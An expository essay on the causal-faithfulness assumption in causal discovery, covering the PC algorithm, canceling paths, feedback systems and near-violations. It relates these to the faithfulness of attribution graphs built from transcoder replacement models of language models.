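# Causal faithfulness and the trustworthiness of attribution graphs from replacement models

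## Causal graphs, replacement models and three meanings of "faithfulness"

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model arrived at one output. Its nodes represent pieces of the prompt, concepts active inside the model and candidate next words, and its arrows represent the effect of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method. It traces these effects through a replacement model, which is a copy of the language model with certain layers replaced by more readable components trained to imitate them. The graph therefore describes the replacement model directly, and describes the original model only to the extent that the two work alike.

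Researchers in causal discovery, an older field, infer from data which variables cause which, and they also draw the result as a graph with arrows. To do this, they rely on an assumption called causal faithfulness, and statisticians and philosophers have long argued over when it fails. Researchers who study neural networks also use the word "faithfulness", but they mean other things by it.

### Causal graphs

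A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Most work on causal discovery uses directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which no route along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Behind the arrows stand structural equations, one for each effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates them with a gas grill:

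- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

In the corresponding graph, each variable on the left side of an equation receives an arrow from every variable on the right side. An arrow from Igniter to Flame shows that Flame depends on Igniter but, unlike the equation, does not specify how.

An intervention sets a variable to a value, overriding whatever normally determines it. Formally, this means replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets Flame to 1, whatever the knob's position. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level doesn't change, because the intervention's effects travel only along arrows that lead away from Flame.

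Observation differs from intervention because a person who sees a low flame also learns something about the gas. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, by Zhang and Spirtes, uses the example of blood clots, which cause chest pain. The probability that a woman has no clot, given that she has no chest pain, differs from the probability that she has no clot after a drug has removed her pain, because the drug acts on the symptom and leaves the clot as it was. Randomized experiments are interventions in this sense, but they are often impossible, so much of causal discovery has to rely on observation.

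To do that, researchers need rules connecting graphs to statistics. The first is the causal Markov condition, under which every variable, given the values of its direct causes, is statistically independent of all other variables except its own direct and indirect effects. The condition assumes that the graph includes every common cause of any two of its variables. In the grill example, someone who knows the state of the flame and whether the meat is on learns nothing more about the meat from the position of the knob.

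A graphical rule called d-separation identifies all the independencies that follow from this condition. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* distinguishes three patterns. In a chain (X → Y → Z) or a fork (X ← Y → Z), X and Z carry information about each other until one conditions on Y, that is, takes its value into account, which blocks the path. A collider (X → Y ← Z) blocks the path by itself, and conditioning on Y opens it. For example, the gas level and the igniter are unrelated, but a cook who presses the igniter and sees no flame can conclude that the gas is off.

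Different graphs can imply exactly the same independencies. The smallest case has three variables:

| Graph | X and Z, ignoring Y | X and Z, given Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent |

In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) showed that the first three graphs are Markov equivalent. The first graph is specified by the probabilities P(x), P(y given x) and P(z given y), and the third by P(y), P(x given y) and P(z given y). Since P(x) × P(y given x) and P(y) × P(x given y) both equal the joint probability of x and y, either set of probabilities determines the other, so any data that fit one graph fit the other equally well. Verma and Pearl also proved the general criterion that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they link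 the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose two causes are not directly linked. More observations cannot distinguish the three graphs, but an intervention on Y would, because it affects only Z in the first graph, only X in the second, and both in the third.

The "dependent" entries in the table do not follow from the Markov condition, which implies only independencies. Zhang and Spirtes point out that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any pattern of independencies. From the Markov condition alone, an investigator who finds X and Z independent could not conclude that an arrow is missing. Causal faithfulness is the converse assumption, that an independence holds in the population only if the graph implies it. This rules out accidental independencies, such as when X affects Z along two routes whose effects exactly cancel.

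Experiments do not remove the problem, because intervening on X would also show no effect in that case. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) therefore works with an interventional version of the assumption, under which every directed path must produce a dependence.

### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. This running record is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as two additions, where h stands for the residual stream:

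- h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))
- h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The attention part moves information between positions. It gives each earlier position a weight and copies information from that position in proportion to the weight. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the numbers out to a wider list of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result back down. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original input plus everything added so far. Researchers can therefore split a later layer's input into contributions from earlier components, which can be positive or negative. Transformers also rescale the numbers along the way, a step called normalization.

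A trained network is itself a causal model, because each number in it has an equation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention on a network as replacing an equation with a constant. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure or set exactly. In that sense, the full causal graph of a language model is already known, but it has millions or billions of unlabeled numbers, so people can't read it. Researchers therefore need a shorter description that people can follow and that is more than what Geiger and colleagues call a "just-so" story.

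Single neurons make poor units for such a description because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each concept to have its own.

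Researchers now prefer to work with features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and are each meant to represent one interpretable concept. One way to get them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features. These features describe what the layer contains, but they don't show how one layer's features produce the next layer's, because an MLP with many nonlinear neurons stands between them.

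A transcoder deals with this by using sparse features to predict the MLP's output from its input, so its features bridge the nonlinear step. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder produces a replacement model. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) describes the move from autoencoders to transcoders as a larger change than researchers, Olah included, appreciated at the time. They had been using autoencoders to model what a network represents, where a poor choice of features could at worst make its computation hard to read. Transcoders model the computation itself, so an account that is neat and looks accurate can still be wrong.

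With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a given prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which freezes the attention patterns and normalization at their values on that prompt and adds error terms to correct every remaining difference. Its activations and outputs then match the original's exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this is not evidence that the two networks compute in the same way, because the error terms guarantee the match.

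### Three meanings of one word

Causal faithfulness is an assumption about how a system's true causes relate to the statistics they generate, and it can be false even when no one has proposed an explanation of the system. The other two meanings of "faithfulness" are standards for judging explanations.

Much of the literature on circuits uses "faithfulness" to mean what is better called behavioral match. A circuit is a small part of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for some task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call a circuit faithful if they can ablate every connection outside it without changing performance on the task. They ablate a connection by replacing the value it carries with the value it would carry on a contrasting prompt. One of their tasks is verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", the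 model should favor "are", and the contrasting prompt has "key" instead of "keys". The score is (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance, b is the whole model's performance on the normal prompts and b′ is its performance on the contrasting ones. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recovered at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) puts the usual target at 80% or more.

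A high score on this measure does not mean that a circuit is unique or that it will work well on new examples. In a network small enough to list every candidate circuit, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several that reproduced the behavior with zero error. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same automated search and found that the better-scoring circuit sometimes behaved worse on new examples.

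Mechanistic faithfulness is the more demanding standard. Ameisen and colleagues use the term for the degree to which a replacement model works by the same mechanisms as the original, and they measure it by perturbing both models and comparing the responses. Olah compares the models to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same ordered list by different steps.

An explanation can have a perfect behavioral match without mechanistic faithfulness, and one example is small enough to check by hand. It comes from *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong for which Kat Dearstyne and Kamal Maher ran experiments. A hand-built network takes four inputs a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and should output 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

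- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so e + f is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they agree. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when the inputs differ within both pairs. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output and never activated a second-layer feature. Four first-layer features, one for each combination of inputs with the answer 1, wrote that answer directly, so the transcoder worked as a lookup table instead of computing in two steps as the network does.

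An idealized version of the table, simpler than the weights the transcoder learned, shows how hard such a difference can be to detect. It has four units. One is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which responds to the case a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, and the others have the signs changed for the other three cases. The sum of the four units equals i on all 16 inputs and on every fractional input between −1 and +1, so the two can't be distinguished by testing inputs in that range, but they can be by an intervention. In the case above, e, g and i are all 1. Forcing e to 0 reduces the network's output to ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, while the lookup units' output stays at 1 because they don't take e as input.

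One commenter on the post cared about a difference in method only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that two networks could multiply differently, one by repeated addition and one by the method taught in school, and still agree on every input. The commenter's position seems reasonable for someone who only wants to forecast outputs, but it is harder to hold for someone who wants to find a step in the computation and suppress it, because the lookup table has no such step.

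Researchers in causal discovery write down the assumptions behind an arrow or a missing arrow, but work on neural networks is often less explicit. *Position* (2026) lists what researchers take for granted when they swap activations between prompts to locate a mechanism, such as that the components they target account for all the causal pathways and that the swap does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Its examples include well-known studies that never stated such assumptions. The same question of which assumptions justify a conclusion applies to an attribution graph, both when it shows no path between two features and when it shows a path that fits everything observed.

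## Causal faithfulness and the paths that cancel

If causal faithfulness holds and two variables are independent, neither directly causes the other. Faithfulness fails when two causal routes cancel exactly. Its defenders usually argue that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. This is reasonable when causal strengths have no reason to match, but the argument is much weaker for systems designed or evolved to keep a quantity steady.

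### From no dependence to no edge

*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) defines faithfulness as the assumption that, for any sets of variables A, B and C in the graph, A and B are dependent given C if C does not d-separate them. C may be empty, which covers ordinary independence. When the causal Markov condition also holds, A and B are independent given C in the population exactly when C d-separates them in the graph.

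If an arrow joins two variables X and Y, no set of other variables can d-separate them, because the arrow itself is an open path. Under causal faithfulness, X and Y must therefore stay dependent given every set of other variables. Zhang and Spirtes call this part of the assumption adjacency-faithfulness. It lets investigators delete the edge between X and Y if they find even one set of other variables, possibly the empty set, given which X and Y are independent.

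The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, turns this test into a procedure for recovering a graph from data:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test each joined pair for independence, conditioning first on nothing, then on one neighboring variable, then on two, and so on. If a test finds independence, delete the edge and record the conditioning set.
3. Look for triples A – B – C in which A and C no longer share an edge. If B was not in the set that separated A from C, make B a collider: A → B ← C.
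4. Orient any remaining edges whose direction follows from the colliders already found and from the ban on cycles.

Step 3 works because A and C can be independent without conditioning on B only if B is a collider. If the causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness hold and every independence test is correct, the algorithm provably finds the true graph up to Markov equivalence.

### A cause that leaves no trace

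Three variables are enough to make the algorithm fail. Let X have variance 1, and let N₁ and N₂ be noise terms that also have variance 1 and are independent of X and of each other:

- Z = X + N₁
- Y = bX + Z + N₂, with b = −1

The true graph has the arrows X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y. A one-unit increase in X raises Y by one unit through Z and lowers it by one unit directly. The covariances are:

- Cov(X, Z) = Var(X) = 1
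- Cov(X, Y) = b × Var(X) + Cov(X, Z) = b + 1 = 0

Substituting the equation for Z into the equation for Y gives Y = −X + X + N₁ + N₂ = N₁ + N₂. X drops out, so X and Y are independent, not just uncorrelated.

The dependence comes back when one holds Z constant. If Z equals some value z, then N₁ = z − X and Y = z − X + N₂, so Y falls by one unit for every unit that X rises. With Gaussian noise, knowing Z cuts the variance of X from 1 to 1/2. The variance of Y is then 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, and the covariance of X and Y is −1/2. The partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains given Z, is −0.5 / √(0.5 × 1.5), or about −0.58. This is a strong relationship, but the PC algorithm never looks for it. With enough data for every test to give the right answer, its run goes as follows:

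| Pair tested | Conditioning on | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | nothing | 0 | delete the edge, record the empty set |
| X and Z | nothing | 0.71 | keep |
| Z and Y | nothing | 0.50 | keep |
| X and Z | Y | 0.82 | keep |
| Z and Y | X | 0.71 | keep |

The remaining edges form the triple X – Z – Y. Since Z was not in the set that separated X from Y, the algorithm makes Z a collider and returns X → Z ← Y. It has deleted the true edge from X to Y and reversed the one from Z to Y. The deletion leads to the reversal, because a chain through Z would have made X and Y dependent.

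If the noise is Gaussian, collecting more data would not expose the mistake, because the wrong graph can generate exactly the same distribution. Let X and Y be independent with variances 1 and 2, and let Z = X + Y/2 plus noise with variance 1/2. Every variance and covariance then matches the true system. Zhang and Spirtes call such a violation of causal faithfulness undetectable, because the data are faithful to a false graph. The two graphs still predict different effects of interventions. In the true system, raising Z by one unit raises Y by one unit, and raising Y has no effect on Z. The algorithm's graph predicts that raising Z will not change Y, and that raising Y by one unit will raise Z by half a unit.

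The best-known illustration comes from a 1976 article by Hesslow. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis (a blood clot in a vein) through their effect on the blood. They also prevent pregnancy, which itself can cause thrombosis. If the two effects were equal, women who took the pill would have thrombosis as often as women who did not. A researcher who measured only pill use, pregnancy and thrombosis would get the same wrong graph as above, with thrombosis as a cause of pregnancy. This error could be serious in practice, because a woman who would not become pregnant anyway gets the added risk from the pill without the offsetting benefit.

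### The measure-zero argument

Defenders of causal faithfulness accept that such cases are possible and argue that they have no chance of occurring. Their argument runs:

1. A violation occurs only if the parameters of the system satisfy some exact equation.
2. The parameter values that satisfy such an equation have measure zero, which means that they take up no volume in the space of all possible values.
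3. The parameters of real systems come from a smooth distribution, under which anything with zero volume has zero probability.
4. Violations therefore have zero probability, and investigators can ignore them.

In the three-variable example, let Z = aX + N₁ and Y = bX + cZ + N₂, with a, b and c free to vary. The covariance of X and Y is then b + ac, so the paths cancel only if b = −ac. Each choice of a, b and c is a point in three-dimensional space, and the points that satisfy this equation form a curved surface, which has zero volume.

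Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved the general result for linear systems with Gaussian noise in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, extended it to discrete variables, where the parameters are the entries in tables of conditional probabilities. The proof starts from the fact that an independence the graph does not imply can hold only where a certain polynomial in the parameters equals zero. For each such independence, one can construct a distribution in which it fails, so the polynomial is not zero everywhere and its solutions have measure zero. A graph has only finitely many independencies to consider, so the solutions for all of them combined still have measure zero.

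Boeken and colleagues have since extended the result beyond these two families. Unrestricted distributions have no natural notion of volume, so they use a topological notion instead and prove that the distributions satisfying causal faithfulness form a dense, open set. "Dense" means that every distribution that violates faithfulness has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. "Open" means that a faithful distribution stays faithful under small enough changes, though the theorem does not guarantee that this margin is large enough to matter in practice.

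The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on the premise that real parameters come from a smooth distribution. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares the situation to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a board with a line drawn on it. The line has no area, but the chance of hitting it also depends on how the throws are distributed. A machine built to aim at the line could hit it every time. Meek himself suggested that the interesting problems in learning from real data concern near-violations of faithfulness, which do take up volume in parameter space.

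### Where the parameters come from

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, disputes the premise with an analogy. The rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, so a real number drawn at random would almost certainly be irrational. People still encounter rational numbers constantly because they do not pick numbers at random, and scientists do not pick the systems they study at random either. Biologists in particular study organisms that have survived, often by holding some internal quantity steady.

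Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the salinity of the water changes with the tides and seasons. This salinity affects the ions in a slug's muscle cells in several ways, but two ion pumps together keep the overall concentration constant, which neither could do alone. Within the range of salinity the slugs normally encounter, the concentration inside the cells is therefore independent of the salinity outside, even though the two are causally connected. Slugs with poorly matched pumps would have died, so even if the pumps' strengths had once varied at random, well-matched pairs would soon have become common.

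This argument proves slightly less than Andersen claims. Andersen describes the measure-zero proof as assuming that all parameter values are equally probable, but Meek's theorem requires only a smooth distribution. A distribution concentrated tightly around the balanced values can still be smooth, and it then gives exact balance a probability of zero. To defeat the premise outright, natural selection would have to give exact balance a nonzero probability. The slugs do make it plausible that close balances are common.

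Andersen also argues that an investigator who doesn't already know the graph can't distinguish a close balance from an exact one, because of measurement error and the timing of measurements. If a system recovers from a disturbance within 50 milliseconds and the instrument takes a reading every 500, the recovery will usually be over before the next reading. The data will then show an independence that faster measurements would have shown to be false.

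Weinberger replies that the whole debate leaves unclear what it means to assign a probability to a coefficient such as b, which is a fixed number within one population. Weinberger argues that b can vary only between populations, and that if it does, the populations must also differ in some other variable, which can be added to the graph.

The philosopher Daniel Steel devised a case to illustrate an objection by Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover. A city improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster and would cause more deaths, so the city hires just enough police to keep deaths at their old level. A graph of roads, speeding and deaths shows two canceling paths. The city chose the number of police based on how dangerous it expected the roads and the speeding to be. Whatever determines that danger influences deaths directly and influences speeding through the city's decision. It is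 therefore a common cause of two variables in the graph, and the causal Markov condition already requires graphs to include common causes. In the larger graph, which allows for cities that hire no extra police, road improvements and deaths are dependent again.

Weinberger treats biological balance as a form of selection bias. Running heats the body and also makes it sweat, which cools it. The two effects match in strength because animals in which they did not match failed to survive. Survival is therefore a collider, a common effect of the two strengths, and researchers who study only living animals condition on it. Conditioning on a collider creates an association between its causes, which in this case is the match between the two strengths.

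If a balance has a cause, then, the investigator has left out a variable or used a selected sample. Weinberger calls balances with no cause coincidental, but he does not claim that they are rare. Two coins that each land heads 90% of the time will both land heads 81% of the time, and their agreement is still a coincidence because nothing coordinates them. He prefers graphs that don't need a balance for two other reasons. They leave no equality between coefficients unexplained, and they predict the observed independence whatever the coefficients are, while a graph with canceling paths can only accommodate it.

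Both reasons favor the wrong answer in the three-variable example. The graph X → Z ← Y implies that X and Y are independent for any coefficients, and it has one fewer arrow than the true graph. Weinberger offers the reasons only as grounds for a provisional choice, and they seem fair for that purpose. His treatment of coordinated balance is harder to apply, because a biologist rarely has data on the animals that died out, and a researcher may have no data from cities that left their police forces alone. Varied data do help when they exist. In a second population with b = −0.5, the covariance of X and Y would be 0.5 instead of 0, which would reveal the missing edge.

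### Systems that hold a value steady

A thermostat resembles a pair of canceling paths, but it maintains the balance through feedback. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, opening a window lets in cold air and also causes the thermostat to turn up the heating, so the room temperature stays the same. Nobody has to match the strength of the heating to the size of the window. The thermostat keeps correcting until the room is back at its set temperature, so the balance survives a larger window or a weaker heater.

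Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows how completely such a system can mislead. Let P be the room's temperature relative to the thermostat's setting, O the output of the heating or cooling, and D the disturbance from the weather. Kennaway's simplest controller follows two equations:

- P = O + D
- rate of change of O = −k × P

The weather and the heating both act directly on the temperature, and the temperature acts on the heating. The weather affects the heating only through the temperature. Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds with k = 100 and a slowly varying random disturbance:

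| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and temperature | yes | 0.002 |
| Weather and temperature | yes | 0.043 |
| Weather and heating | no | −0.999 |

Kennaway estimates that correlations below about 0.05 in these runs are indistinguishable from zero. The pattern of correlations is thus the reverse of the causal one, with no visible correlation on the direct links and an almost perfect one where there is no direct link. This happens because the second equation makes P proportional to the rate of change of O. A quantity that stays within fixed bounds is uncorrelated in the long run with its own rate of change, since it passes through any given level going up as often as going down. This holds for every positive k at which the system is stable, so no parameter needs tuning and the measure-zero argument does not apply.

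Kennaway concludes that no method that requires causal faithfulness can be applied to control systems. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that violations of faithfulness are widespread and that the measure-zero argument does not cover them, but revises the earlier account of them as canceling paths. The paper's example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. A brief change in the engine's load affects its speed a moment later, and each speed affects the next, but the influence fades along this chain without a second path opposing it. Once the engine has settled, its speed is independent of the original change.

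Weinberger nevertheless regards these violations as harmless, as long as investigators use a model suited to their time scale. Turning on an oven warms a thermostat-controlled room for a few minutes, but in a real sense it does not cause the room's temperature over the following day. A graph of the long run can therefore correctly omit the arrow from the oven to the room's temperature.

Whether this answers Kennaway depends on what the graph is for. Treating the weather as the direct cause of the heating bill is enough to forecast the bill. But explaining how the controller works requires the link through the temperature, since a broken sensor would disable the controller, and that link can't be detected from the long-run correlations.

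### Independence without opposing routes

A single causal link can also vanish from the data if its effect changes sign. *When Dependence Disappears* (2026) gives a toy example in which more predators slow the growth of the prey population in one phase of the ecological cycle and speed it up in the other. If the system spends equal time in each phase, data pooled over both may show almost no relationship. According to the article, this can happen naturally in nonlinear systems, without anyone adjusting a coefficient, because the system's long-run behavior determines how much time it spends in each state.

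The argument is sound as far as it goes, but an even split between phases is also a kind of balance. If the effect is +1 in one phase and −1 in the other, the average effect is zero when each phase takes up half the time, but 0.2 when the positive phase takes up 60%. The article acknowledges that exact cancellation is rare, and its case depends on effects too weak to detect in a realistic sample. It describes a mechanism for such effects but does not measure how often they occur.

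Other violations come from how investigators define their variables. Zhang and Spirtes discuss an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A man is about to set off a bomb with his right hand when a dog bites it, so he presses the button with his left. The bite affects how he presses the button (right hand, left hand or not at all), and how he presses it affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion. There is only one path from the bite to the explosion, so cancellation can't explain this. The middle variable combines which hand the man uses with whether he presses the button at all. The bite changes only which hand he uses, while the explosion depends only on whether he presses the button.

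The exclusive-or is a starker case, because even directly linked variables look unrelated. In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2021), X and Z are independent tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1. Their common effect Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, except that noise occasionally flips the result. Zhang and Spirtes describe an equivalent setup with a bell that rings with probability 0.2 if two coins match and 0.8 if they don't. Whether the first coin lands heads or tails, the second is equally likely to match it or not, so the bell rings with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Knowing how one coin landed therefore doesn't help you predict the bell, but knowing both lets you predict it correctly 80% of the time.

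Here no path cancels another, and no parameter has to match any other. Meek's theorem still applies because the coins must be exactly fair. If the second coin landed heads with probability 0.6, the bell would ring with probability 0.44 after the first coin landed heads and 0.56 after it landed tails, and a large enough sample would reveal the link. But a probability of exactly one half arises much more easily than an exact match between two unrelated causal strengths. An experimenter who assigns each of two treatments by a fair coin toss produces it on purpose. If each treatment helps only in the absence of the other, the outcome can then follow the same pattern as the bell.

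In this case all three pairs are independent, so the PC algorithm deletes all three edges in its first round of tests and wrongly returns a graph with no arrows. Unlike with the canceling triangle, an investigator can detect this violation by testing the three variables together. A graph with no arrows implies that they are jointly independent, in which case all three would equal 1 with probability 1/8, but with a noise probability of p the actual figure is p/4. The test shows that something connects the variables but not which way the arrows point, because each variable is a noisy exclusive-or of the other two. Marx and colleagues prove that one of them must be the common effect of the others, but data on these three variables alone cannot identify which one.

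## Near-violations and weaker assumptions

The measure-zero argument covers only exact violations of causal faithfulness. With a finite sample, near-violations cause the same errors as exact ones, because the paths cancel almost completely and leave a dependence too weak to detect.

### When paths almost cancel

In the three-variable example, Z = X + N₁ and Y = bX + Z + N₂, and the two routes from X to Y cancel when b = −1. Suppose b is −0.9 instead:

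- Y = 0.1X + N₁ + N₂
- Cov(X, Y) = 0.1 and Var(Y) = 0.01 + 2 = 2.01
- Correlation of X and Y = 0.1 / √2.01, or about 0.07

Causal faithfulness now holds, so with unlimited data the PC algorithm would keep all three edges, but with a finite sample it may not. At the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs roughly 1,600 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07. With 500 observations, the test misses it about two times in three. The other correlations are all above 0.5 in size, so when the test misses this one, the algorithm deletes only the edge between X and Y and returns X → Z ← Y, as it did when b was −1.

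The deleted edge is strong, since a one-unit increase in X lowers Y by 0.9 when Z is held constant. An experiment that changed X without holding Z constant would also reveal little, because Y would rise by only 0.1.

More data solves the problem for this value of b but not for values closer to −1:

| b | Correlation of X and Y | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.07 | 1,600 |
| −0.99 | 0.007 | 157,000 |
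| −0.999 | 0.0007 | 15.7 million |

For any sample size, some values of b make the correlation too small for the test to detect reliably. With a million observations and b = −0.9999, the test is barely more likely to detect the correlation than it would be to report one if none existed.

Statisticians describe this problem using two kinds of consistency. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution that its assumptions allow, the probability of error approaches zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the worst error probability across all those distributions approaches zero. Only uniform consistency lets an investigator choose a sample size in advance that keeps the risk of error below a given limit, whatever the true parameters are. The PC algorithm is pointwise consistent under the causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness. Robins, Scheines and colleagues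 (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, proved that when the time order of the variables is unknown, no method that ever gives a definite answer can be uniformly consistent under those two assumptions.

Every statistical test has trouble detecting tiny effects, and investigators usually tolerate this because such effects rarely matter. Here, however, the algorithm's graph leaves out a large effect, the influence of Z on Y. As b approaches −1, that influence stays just as strong, but data from the two systems become impossible to tell apart.

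### How common near-violations are

One response is to assume that near-violations do not occur. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, define λ-strong faithfulness for linear systems with Gaussian noise. It requires that whenever a set of variables does not d-separate two others, the correlation between those two given that set is larger than λ in absolute value. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary causal faithfulness. With b = −0.9, the three-variable system satisfies the condition for λ = 0.05 but not for λ = 0.1. Zhang and Spirtes prove that the standard algorithms are uniformly consistent under this assumption for any fixed λ above zero.

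Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, asked how many systems this assumption excludes. They began with three variables, where Z = aX + N₁ and Y = bX + cZ + N₂, and let each coefficient range from −1 to 1, so that every system is a point in a cube. Three variables have six correlations to consider, one for each pair with and without conditioning on the third variable. Each correlation vanishes on a surface inside the cube. Three of the surfaces are flat (a = 0, b = 0 and c = 0), and the other three are curved:

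- b = −ac, where X and Y are uncorrelated
- a = bc, where X and Z are uncorrelated given Y
- c(1 + a²) = −ab, where Z and Y are uncorrelated

Strong faithfulness also excludes every point near these surfaces, so each surface becomes a slab with volume. Larger graphs have far more slabs. Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 256 possible conditioning sets, which gives 11,520 combinations, although some of these are d-separated and produce no slab. Denser graphs also have more paths between variables, which makes the surfaces curve more sharply, so the slabs around them fill more of the space.

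Uhler and colleagues then generated 10,000 random graphs for each combination of size and density, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They also proved lower bounds for particular graph shapes. The table applies those bounds to ten variables and shows the share of systems that violate λ-strong faithfulness. Its first row gives the number of observations needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size λ.

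| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations needed | 780 | 78,000 | 7.8 million |
| Random graphs, two neighbors per variable on average | nearly all | about 90% | about 70% |
| Tree, with one path between any two variables | at least 61% | at least 9% | at least 1% |
| Ring, with two routes from one variable to another | at least 99% | at least 37% | at least 4% |
| Eight parallel routes from one variable to another | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | at least 64% |

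Even with millions of observations, then, most sparse ten-variable systems in the simulation contained some dependence that would be hard to detect.

Some of these near-violations come from weak causes, which an investigator might not mind missing. To separate these from cancellations, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This greatly reduced the share of violations in trees, where there is no second path to cancel the first. It helped less in rings and hardly at all in graphs with many parallel routes, where strong effects can offset each other in many ways.

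A single weak correlation anywhere makes the whole system count as a violation, so these percentages overstate the practical damage in one respect and don't measure what fraction of edges an algorithm would get wrong. The PC algorithm also doesn't need every one of these correlations, but counting only those between directly linked variables, with small conditioning sets, lowered the percentages only slightly. The results also depend on the uniform distribution of coefficients. Uhler and colleagues note that a distribution with more weight near zero would produce more violations, and one with more weight near −1 and 1 would produce fewer.

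The problem also depends on not knowing the order of the variables. An investigator who knew that X comes before Z and Z before Y, and had measured every common cause, could estimate b directly by regressing Y on X and Z. A value of −0.9 would then be easy to detect, however closely the two routes canceled.

### Asking for less than causal faithfulness

Another response is to look for assumptions weaker than causal faithfulness but still strong enough to learn something from. In their later paper on detecting violations, Zhang and Spirtes show that the PC algorithm uses only two parts of the assumption. The first, adjacency-faithfulness, concerns directly linked variables and justifies deleting edges.

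The second part, orientation-faithfulness, justifies the search for colliders. It applies to any triple A – B – C in which A and C share no edge. A and C must be dependent given every set that includes B if B is a collider, and given every set that excludes B if it is not. Violations of causal faithfulness that break neither condition do not cause the algorithm to make errors. In a chain A → B → C → D, for example, A and D might be independent because A's influence dies out before it reaches D, and the algorithm would still recover the chain's edges and correctly find no colliders.

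Orientation-faithfulness has the advantage of being testable. If adjacency-faithfulness and the causal Markov condition hold, the algorithm finds the right edges, and some set of variables must separate A from C. The Markov condition guarantees a separating set without B if B is a collider, and one with B if it is not. When orientation-faithfulness fails, a set of the other kind also separates A from C. B is then in some separating sets but not others, which cannot happen in any DAG if causal faithfulness holds.

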